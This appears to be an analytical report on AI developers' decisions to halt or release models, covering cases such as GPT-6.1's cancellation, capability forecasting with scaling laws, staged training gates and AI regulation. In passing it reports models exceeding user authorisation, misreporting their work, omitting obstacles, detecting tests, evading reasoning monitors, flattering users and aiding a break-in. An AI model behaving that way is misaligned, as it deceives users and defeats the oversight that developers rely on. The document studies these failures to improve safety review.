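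OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions truthfully. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

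OpenAI's own tests produced bad results shortly before launch, and the company acted on them, so a developer does not always release a model once it has paid for it. How strong this case is as evidence about sunk costs depends on how much money OpenAI would have lost by stopping.

GPT-6.1 probably added little to what OpenAI had already spent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, which was too soon to pretrain a new model from scratch unless the company had been pretraining two models in parallel. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can improve its models "sometimes without major new training runs". It most likely made GPT-6.1 by further post-training an existing pretrained model.

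Suppose the pretrained model had cost $500 million. If GPT-6.1's new training cost 1 to 30 per cent of that, the share Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's first reasoning models, it would have cost between $5 million and $150 million. The real figure could be higher, since developers have expanded reinforcement learning since those models. But with a possible loss of $10 billion, even $150 million of new spending would raise a rational developer's stopping threshold by only 1.5 percentage points.

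OpenAI kept the older part of its investment. It planned to use the same pretrained model for further research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a summary of the original Wall Street Journal report. It also kept what it had learned from the failed tests.

OpenAI still had other models to sell after the cancellation. Customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra, and the company had released the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the 6.1 series. The tests covered deceptive behaviour towards users and respect for warnings. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out.

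If OpenAI expected to have a better model soon, cancelling GPT-6.1 cost it only the extra profit from selling GPT-6.1 instead of GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Suppose that profit was $200 million and the possible loss from releasing GPT-6.1 was $10 billion. Ignoring other costs, OpenAI should then have withheld the model if the risk of that loss was above 2 per cent. In the earlier example, where the developer had nothing else to sell, the threshold after training was 28 per cent. Guedj and Scharfstein found a similar contrast in drug development, where companies with only one viable drug were slower to drop it.

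The fault also made GPT-6.1 a worse product, because customers don't want an assistant that hides what it has done or uses their other software without asking. So OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop, as Pfizer did with torcetrapib. But Astra's hacking ability mainly endangered people other than its customers, and OpenAI released that model after adding safeguards. With only two cases, the difference in outcome could be a coincidence, and the safeguards may well have been adequate.

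### Did GPT-6.2 meet the same standard?

GPT-6.2 Astra is a test of whether OpenAI kept to the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed. It is clearly the more useful model. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of multi-step office work, at less than a third of the cost.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as Mowshowitz summarises it, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the system that monitors its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to trick into giving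 forbidden help. Before release, it adjusted what they refuse, which Mowshowitz thinks only partly solved the problem.

GPT-6.2, like GPT-6.1, did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting honestly on its work, but OpenAI went ahead with GPT-6.2 after holding back GPT-6.1. The decline may have been smaller, or the tests may have measured different things. GPT-6.1 had also failed to stay within its instructions, a problem GPT-6.2 apparently did not have. OpenAI may also have been less willing to hold back a second model in two months. Telling these explanations apart would require both models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI considered good enough.

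Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly misaligned, meaning it often did not behave as its developer intended. If each new model only has to do about as well as the last, the standard depends on what the company happened to release before. As models become more capable, the same rate of bad behaviour can do more harm.

### A delay before pretraining

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and make the model more likely to behave as intended. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

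This is the only one of the seven halts that came before the main spending on training, when stopping is cheapest. But Anthropic postponed the model rather than cancelling it, and had no bad test result to act on. The case shows that a developer can find a reason to wait even before it has a model to test, but not whether Anthropic would cancel a project at this stage because of a worrying forecast.

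The direct cost could be fairly small. If the largest cluster that Epoch AI considered for GPT-4.5 stood idle for six weeks at $2 per chip-hour, the cost would be about $200 million. Anthropic's cluster may be much larger, but it is unlikely to stand idle, since the company recently spent billions on short-term capacity. The delay may do more harm to its lead over competitors. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than a year. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has also acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

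Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. The rise doesn't mean that investors welcomed the delay. The company had been on the stock market for only eleven days, and newly listed shares often move sharply for other reasons. Amodei announced the delay in an essay of more than 4,000 words that also set out his proposals for regulation, so investors could have been reacting to something else in it. They may also have thought that six weeks would make little difference to profits.

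A fair test would compare the rise in Anthropic's share price with its usual daily movements and with how similar companies' shares moved that day. Even without that test, the rise is some evidence that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down. Managers who expect investors to do so might overrule their reviewers to protect the share price. Investors might still react differently if a company cancelled a finished model that they had expected to bring in revenue.

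### Reviews that companies cut short or overruled

OpenAI has also gone ahead when reviewers were short of time or had doubts. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. If the report is right, the launch date determined how long the review could last, much as deadlines seem to hurry some drug approvals.

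In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw the update within days and later admitted that it had made the wrong decision.

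Sunk costs probably had little to do with that override. An update costs far less than a new model, and OpenAI could easily have kept the previous version. Instead, it trusted figures that looked good over testers who could report only an impression. An earlier review would not have helped much, because the testers needed the updated model to notice the problem. A rule delaying release until someone had investigated their doubts might have helped more.

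Outsiders sometimes can't tell how thorough a review was. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. The company may have tested that version just as carefully, but readers of the card had no way to check.

Developers can also change a rule so that they don't have to override it. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. It argued in its new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision for when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument has some merit, but a developer under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a less careful rival.

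Anthropic paused some training a few months after weakening its promise, and later delayed pretraining. OpenAI slowed Astra under a written rule it had kept. A company can evidently halt without a written promise. It is harder to say whether such a promise makes a halt more likely, because both companies were responding to serious incidents at about the same time.

OpenAI's written rule also leaves the decision with its executives. A group of senior staff advises on which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune that the industry needs predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

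### How much these cases can prove

Three of the seven halts followed incidents, not scheduled reviews. An incident is harder to dispute than a test result, because the harm or trespass has already happened and outsiders may know about it. A company that stops after its models break into another company's systems might still ignore a worrying score that only its own staff have seen. Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-6.1 provide better evidence of how companies respond to reviews, and of the three, only GPT-6.1 was cancelled.

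The companies were also under unusual pressure. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, and some people in the industry saw the summer's pauses as a direct result. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

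The safety concerns may still have been sincere. But at such a time, a halt can improve a company's reputation, whereas Umphres's experiments suggest that people usually think less of those who abandon an investment. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave. The same managers might decide differently in a year when safety gets less attention.

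Halts are also easier to see than overrides. Suppose late reviews at one company found good reason to stop ten models. If managers withheld three and announced it each time, but quietly released the other seven, outsiders would see three halts and no overrides, and might conclude that the override rate was zero when it was 70 per cent. Some halts stay hidden too, because a company can drop a model that nobody outside has heard of. The public might never have learned of the research model that OpenAI deactivated if it hadn't helped to break into Hugging Face. Public cases could therefore understate or overstate the override rate, though a company has more reason to hide an override than a halt.

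Finally, nobody can compare similar warnings at different stages. A test of whether timing changes the decision would need a developer's response to the same estimate of risk before and after training. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had no such estimate before pretraining, and OpenAI received its bad news about GPT-6.1 when the model was nearly ready to launch. The two decisions also came from different companies, two months apart, and concerned different kinds of risk.

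## Forecasting a model's risks before training it

Before a model is trained, reviewers cannot test it, so they use the developer's plans and the results of smaller models to forecast what it will be able to do and what harm could follow. An early review relies mainly on these forecasts, so its value depends on how accurate they are and whether anyone has to act on them.

### From small runs to an estimate of harm

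A forecast usually starts from a scaling law, a curve that relates training compute to the model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. Researchers began fitting these curves to language models around 2020. OpenAI later used a similar curve to forecast GPT-4's results on programming problems from models trained with about a thousandth of its compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025).

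Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁵ operations (the single calculations that chips perform) and has trained two small models, one with 10²² operations and one with 10²³. Their losses are 2.40 and 2.19. If no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.70, the small models are 0.70 and 0.49 above that floor, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the gap. Two more tenfold increases give a loss of

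1.70 + 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.94.

A real developer would train many more small models, partly to estimate the floor. Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists forecast the loss of five particle physics models to within 1 per cent, although the largest used 113 times as much compute as any model they had fitted the curve to. An error of up to 1 per cent here would put the loss between 1.92 and 1.96.

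The developer then converts the loss into a benchmark score. Say the small models scored 15 and 32 per cent on a set of hacking tasks. Researchers often use an S-shaped curve for this, since a score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. The curve through these two points is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 4.67 × (2.19 − loss) − 0.754,

which gives 60 per cent at a loss of 1.94. The possible error in the loss moves this by about two points either way. Noise in the small models' scores matters more. If the second model's true score was 30 or 34 per cent, the forecast becomes 55 or 65 per cent, and both errors together stretch the range from 53 to 67. The choice of curve matters too. Krajewski and colleagues go straight from compute C to the score Q with the formula

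−log Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. On the same two scores, their formula gives 66 per cent instead of 60.

Next, the developer has to decide what the score means for real-world risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a fictional example of a suitable rule. If a model reaches 60 per cent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking competition tasks, the developer must meet a certain security standard to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. With a forecast of 53 to 67 per cent, the developer can't know whether the model will reach that threshold. Setting the threshold is also difficult. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chances of a successful attack by ten percentage points, but they admit that such links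 are still hard to establish.

The last step is to estimate how likely a model with dangerous abilities is to cause harm. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model could carry out serious attacks at 60 per cent, and the chance that such a model would cause serious harm despite safeguards at 30 per cent. The risk is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent, the level at which the developer in the earlier example would have stopped before training. But if the developer could defend any figure from 40 to 80 per cent for the first chance and from 10 to 50 per cent for the second, the risk could range from 4 to 40 per cent. Two honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to train the model, and most of their disagreement would come from the last two steps, where scaling laws don't help.

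### How accurate forecasts of test scores are

Researchers have mostly measured the accuracy of the middle step, from compute or loss to a benchmark score. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments and forecast their largest models' scores on twelve benchmarks. They missed by two percentage points on average, and by nearly six on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Predicting the loss first, and then the scores from it, raised the average error from 1.5 points to about 4.5, because errors in the predicted loss grew when converted into scores. However, the models they forecast used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the models used to fit the forecasts, whereas the worked example extrapolates a hundredfold.

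Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used models trained with less compute to forecast how often a model trained with more would solve maths problems. The forecasts became reliable only when the largest of the trial models had at least about a hundredth of the final model's compute. A developer that wants a good forecast may therefore have to pay for a fairly large trial model first, though that model would cost only about 1 per cent as much as the final run.

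Performance on hard tests is also difficult to forecast, because small models get almost everything wrong and leave no trend to extend. This is a serious problem for safety, since the abilities that worry reviewers most are often ones that small models lack. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden, and measuring how their scores change with the size of the hint. Even a small model scores above zero with enough help. A single curve fitted to both compute and hint size can then forecast how a large model will score without any hint.

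They tested this on GSM8K by using models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The larger model scored 25.9 per cent. The forecast was within three points of that, while the forecast from an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across three benchmarks and several families of models, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

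This is probably the most useful recent advance for early review, because it forecasts abilities that small models don't yet show. But the model whose score it forecast used only a hundredth of the compute in the worked example, and frontier models use more than that example. The method also needs worked solutions, or a stronger model to help the weaker one, so it suits known kinds of attack better than new ones.

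Lourie, Hu and Cho reported less encouraging results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or showed no clear trend. Predictability also depended on the details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one research group's data but followed a clean curve in another's. Some of these tasks might become predictable with better methods, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. Until then, a developer who can predict a model's scores in school maths can't assume that the same method will predict its scores in virology.

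Some newer methods do not assume a fixed curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network learned to forecast scores from the records of many earlier training runs. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the usual S-shaped curves. Because it relies partly on a model's own early results, it would help more once a run has begun.

### Reinforcement learning and added tools

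Most of these studies forecast what a model can do after pretraining. Developers now put much more effort into post-training, which can change a model's abilities substantially with little change in pretraining compute.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used data from thousands of models to estimate the best score that post-training could achieve at each level of pretraining compute. They then checked whether the estimates held for models released later. The estimates held well on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding them because developers were getting more out of the same pretraining, so a forecast based on pretraining compute would have been too low. Mathematics is one of the subjects where reinforcement learning works best. Programming ability, and therefore hacking ability,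 may well exceed such forecasts too, since a computer can check the answers automatically.

Reinforcement learning also has scaling laws, but they are less dependable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes accurately predicting the final result of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early stages. But that forecast came after the run had started, and different training methods levelled off at different scores. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues from experiments in a computer game that no such law holds for every kind of task.

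Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess, where they could control every stage of training. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and a small test in mathematics showed a similar pattern. A developer might therefore be able to forecast both stages together. But on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never made before. Average performance was predictable, but some individual abilities would have been very hard to see in advance, and a safety reviewer may care about just one of them.

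Better tools can change a model's results by far more than any error in the worked extrapolation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them after several. Forecasters therefore have to state which tools they assume, and should revise the forecast when better ones appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

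### What forecasters expected of 2025

People have also forecast the progress of the whole field, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the outcomes. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made statistical forecasts for January 2026 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The table gives the statistical forecasts for models with well-designed tools, next to the survey's median answers.

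| Benchmark | Survey forecast for end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | – | 40.7% |

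Most of these forecasts are good, considering how fast scores were rising. The largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark most directly about a dangerous ability, where both groups guessed too low. Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high. Their median estimate was 30 per cent, and OpenAI did raise the rating. That alone doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen quite often. But many of them had explained that they didn't expect models to give beginners meaningful help with such weapons, and Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated this.

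Forecasts can also be too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. Two misses on dangerous abilities are still a reason to leave a safety margin.

Pimpale and colleagues tested several methods on 38 older models before making their forecasts. The best method based on a model's release date had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, and the best based on its training compute had an error of about 10. Release date probably did better because it also reflects improvements in training methods, which compute alone does not capture. A developer can forecast better than an outsider because it knows its own methods, but a forecast that relies on this knowledge is harder for outsiders to check.

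### Preparing safeguards before the final run

A developer can use even a rough forecast to decide what to prepare. Campos and colleagues, writing for the non-profit SaferAI, want developers to do most of their risk management before the final training run. A developer would first write down how much risk it will tolerate. It would then work out which test results signal danger, and how well its safeguards must perform if the model reaches them. It would use scaling laws to estimate which of these results the planned model is likely to reach, so that staff could build the safeguards in time. After that, the developer would only have to test the model, look for risks it had missed, and check that the safeguards work. If the safeguards fell short, it would have to stop until they were good enough.

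They give two reasons for this timing. Strong security takes a long time to build, and people who do this work long before release are under less commercial pressure to compromise on safety to meet a deadline. Deadlines seem to have hurried some drug approvals and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, which supports the second reason. Writing down the limits early also makes it harder to raise them once the model exists, and the nuclear regulator's combined licence does the same for power stations. But a developer can still change its own limits, so the protection depends on outsiders being able to object.

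This use of forecasts also makes their errors less costly. A developer that cancels a project because of a false alarm loses the whole value of the model, while one that only strengthens its security has paid for something it will probably need for a later model anyway. OpenAI delayed Astra for 27 days while it strengthened safeguards against hacking. An accurate forecast, acted on months earlier, might have shortened that delay.

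Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes using precursory capabilities as early-warning signs. These are simpler skills that a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about such a skill as soon as they found it, well before any model reached a danger threshold. This method doesn't require a curve, because a reviewer can check which of the necessary skills the current model has and judge how far the next one might get.

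METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies some way behind the leaders. Before training a much larger model, a company using it would have to argue, from test results and scaling laws, that the new model won't pass a danger threshold without the right safeguards in place. A third party would have to approve the argument.

### Telling governments before training starts

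At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to share details with trusted bodies such as their own governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, describes what companies could share. Before a training run, a company would state when it will start and finish training, how much compute and what kinds of data it will use, and how capable it expects the model to be. It would also say how it will protect the model, which testers will examine it, and how much time they will have.

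Companies already have this information, so collecting it would take little work. The bigger drawback is that rivals could use it to infer a launch date or a budget, so Belfield suggests giving some details only to governments. Outside testers now often get only days with a model. A few months' notice would let them reserve staff for the date when training ends and prepare their tests in advance, though the company would still decide how long they have with the model.

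If a company has to notify a government before training a model, the government learns about the risks while the company can still stop without losing much money, though notice alone doesn't make it stop. A company that has told a government it expects a model to be safe will also find it harder to explain later why it is releasing a dangerous one.

### AI forecasters inside the company

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes letting forecasts trigger regulation. A government agency, or a body working for one, would run several AI models as evaluators. These evaluators could read each developer's code, training records and research notes, but not change them. Each would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the company carried on as planned. If the estimates passed a set level, regulators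 would step in, most naturally by pausing further development. Companies would also need permission for any training run whose forecast risk was above a certain level.

Every forecast would have to be precise enough that a bet on it could be settled. Abaluck gives an example in which OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 by June 2028 without extra protection against biological misuse. Evaluators would estimate the chance that the model contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people within the following year.

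This proposal addresses sunk costs directly, because the evaluators and the regulator would have no money invested in the model. It would also let the company end a pause once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. OpenAI, by contrast, reserved for itself the decision of when to end its September pause.

It is hard to know whether the forecasts are any good. Abaluck reports that the best AI forecasters now do about as well as the median member of the public who takes part in forecasting, but still worse than people with a proven record. He wants to test them on frequent events, such as release dates or the test scores of unreleased models, and to use human experts alongside them until they have proved accurate. But skill at forecasting release dates may not carry over to disasters, which are too rare to check those forecasts directly. If the true risk of a disaster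 were 10 per cent a year, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance of ten years without one. At 2 per cent a year, that chance would be about 82 per cent, so a decade without a disaster would be consistent with either forecast.

Abaluck doesn't set the level that would trigger a pause, which he leaves to later work. He accepts that companies might hide information, and proposes heavy penalties for it. He also accepts that the AI systems might collude, and suggests using models from different makers without telling companies which ones. To protect trade secrets, evaluators would run on isolated machines and release only their estimates and sealed explanations. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they would work against a very capable model.

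### What the law asks for, and when

The law has so far required much less than this before training. The table shows what three laws require, or would have required, at each stage. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and the state passed SB 53 a year later.

| Law | Before or during training | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Notice to the European Commission; a safety framework; light tests at set points | Full risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | Reports of serious incidents |
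| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Written safety protocol; protection against theft; ability to shut the model down | Assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm | Yearly outside audits; incident reports within 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, but no separate step for each model | Published summary of risk assessments | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use |

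Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the conditions for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies plan their compute well ahead, so they will often know before training ends that a model will cross this threshold, as the Act's preamble notes. The company doesn't need permission to continue. Belfield adds that the Act's documentation rules cover some of the other information on his list.

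The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a forecast. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. But the full assessment comes just before release, after the company has spent the money on training.

SB 1047 would have required developers to do more of this work before training. Before starting to train a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, a developer would have had to write down its tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It would have had to set these limits before it had a finished model to defend, though it wouldn't have needed a regulator's approval. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public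 a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The evidence on post-training and tools partly supports that objection.

SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a company promises in its framework to make a forecast before each training run, California can fine it for not making one. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a frontier training run costs.

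New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in January 2027. New York's will require companies to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a company made the forecasts it promised, though a yearly audit may come after the model is on sale.

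President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Belfield cites, went further and required companies to report training runs they were planning as well as those under way. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. None of these laws resembles the American rule for dams and oil leases, which requires an agency to finish its study before it commits to a project.

### Surprises, shaded forecasts and false reassurance

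Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that anyone can reliably forecast dangerous abilities from today's models. Warning signs may appear between two rounds of tests, only shortly before the danger. They may also appear at the same moment as the danger, if one improvement in training produces both. A breakthrough could also skip the expected sequence.

They are right that a forecast can't rule out surprises. But they make a similar complaint about tests on finished models, which can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, so early and late review share part of this weakness. For harm that a model could do during training or internal use, an unreliable forecast may still be better than a more reliable test that comes too late. Large surprises should also be rarer when each model is a modest step up from the last, which is a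 reason for developers to increase compute gradually.

A company that wants to train a model has a motive to make its forecast look safe. Belfield proposes checking the company's figures against each other. If a company says it will use 50,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. A company that had declared only a third of that would need to explain the discrepancy. This works well for compute and dates, but less well for the expected level of danger, which is a matter of judgement. Governments could also compare what a company tells them with what it tells investors, who would rather hear that the next model will be extremely capable.

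The best check on a company's forecasts is probably its own record over several models. If it writes down a forecast before each training run and publishes the result afterwards, outsiders can see whether it always guesses too low. Companies may also be more open than people expect. Epoch AI found that many forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they thought companies would avoid reporting high ones.

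A mistaken forecast of safety could lead the people who test the finished model to take warnings less seriously, even if they reason carefully. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the developer uses the same test as before, which catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and raises an alarm on 30 per cent of harmless ones. An alarm raises the estimated risk to 40 per cent, so the developer in the earlier example would stop. If a mistaken forecast had persuaded its reviewers that the initial risk was only 5 per cent, the same alarm would raise their estimate to just 12 per cent, and they would release the model.

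The developer can reduce this danger by setting the pass mark before training and by using some testers who haven't seen the forecast. It can also treat a large forecasting error as a warning in itself. If the developer's staff expected a score of 53 to 67 per cent and the model gets 80, they have misunderstood something about its training and have good reason to distrust their other forecasts for the same model.

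## Committing resources in stages, with conditions for going on

Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether to proceed based on a forecast made before training, while a test of the finished model comes after the money has been spent. Under staged commitment, the developer releases the money in steps, each conditional on passing a review set in advance, so it learns something about the model before spending the full amount.

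To commit resources in stages, the developer splits the training run into parts and holds a review, or gate, between them. Before the run starts, it writes down what it will test at each gate and which results would require it to stop. It also names who decides, preferably someone who did not propose the model, and arranges other work for the chips in case the run ends early.

The wording of the condition can decide the outcome, because tests on a half-trained model are often inconclusive. If the rule is to stop when the tests find danger, an unclear result lets the run continue. If the rule is to continue only when the tests show the risk is low enough, the same result stops the run, at least until someone finds a better test.

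### Three gates in a billion-dollar run

The developer in the earlier example expects its model to be worth $3 billion. Training costs $1 billion and release another $0.2 billion, and the developer would lose $10 billion if the model did serious harm. Suppose it puts gates after 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the training money. Once it has spent a share f, finishing and releasing the model is worth, in billions,

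3 − 0.2 − (1 − f) − 10p,

where p is the chance of serious harm. The stopping threshold is therefore (1.8 + f) / 10. That is 19 per cent at the first gate, 21 at the second and 24 at the third, compared with 18 per cent before training and 28 afterwards.

These figures apply when stopping saves all the money the developer has not yet spent. Under a take-or-pay contract, stopping saves only what the chips are worth in some other use. The table shows the thresholds if that other use is worth all, half or none of the remaining cost.

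| Training money spent | Other work worth the full cost | Worth half | Worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| 10% | 19% | 23.5% | 28% |
| 30% | 21% | 24.5% | 28% |
| 60% | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| All | 28% | 28% | 28% |

If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the gates don't lower the threshold, because the developer pays for the whole run whatever it decides. Finding more valuable work for the chips can lower the threshold as much as testing earlier does. At the 30 per cent gate, raising the value of other work from half the cost to all of it lowers the threshold by 3.5 points. Moving the review from the 60 per cent gate to the 30 per cent gate lowers it by 3 points.

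*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models two ways a company could use its compute during a pause. In the first, the company uses all of it to serve customers, including the share it had used for safety research. This brings in money, which makes the pause cheaper. In the second, the company moves the share it had used for improving its models to safety research and leaves the customers' share unchanged. The reallocated compute earns nothing directly, but the research could lower p and so let the run resume.

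A developer is more willing to stop at an early gate, but the tests there catch fewer dangerous models. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that the tests raise an alarm on 30 per cent of harmless models at every gate. They catch 50 per cent of dangerous models at the first gate, 75 per cent at the second and 80 per cent at the third. After an alarm, the estimated risk that the model is dangerous is 16 per cent at the first gate, 22 per cent at the second and 23 per cent at the third. If the developer held only one of these reviews, an alarm would stop the run only at the second gate, where the risk is just above the threshold for stopping. At the first gate the evidence is too weak, and at the third the developer would save too little by stopping.

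The best place for the gate depends on the numbers assumed, but it is likely to come soon after tests begin to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. A developer might bring that point forward by copying the half-trained model, giving the copy some post-training and testing it. The developer would also need gates during post-training, since reinforcement learning can bring out abilities that the pretrained model hardly showed.

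### How a developer can pass every gate

The choice considered so far has been between stopping at a gate and going all the way to release. If there are more gates ahead, the developer can instead pay for just the next stage and then reassess, which commits less money at once.

Suppose the estimated risk at the first gate is 23 per cent. Finishing and releasing the model would lose the developer $0.4 billion on average, so it should stop. But suppose it expects a perfect test at the second gate, which is only $200 million away. If the model proves harmless, the developer will finish it for a further gain of $2.1 billion, and otherwise it will stop there. Going on is now worth

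−0.2 + 0.77 × 2.1 = +1.42.

With a test that good ahead of it, the developer should pass the first gate at any risk below about 90 per cent.

That is sensible if the better test arrives. If it doesn't, and the estimate stays at 23 per cent, the developer should still stop at the second gate, where the threshold is 21. But it may continue, because its staff are hopeful about the tests at the third gate and the next part costs only $300 million. The threshold there is 24 per cent, so a risk of 23 is acceptable. The developer has now passed all three gates with a model that it would never have started training, and its only mistake was being too optimistic about its tests.

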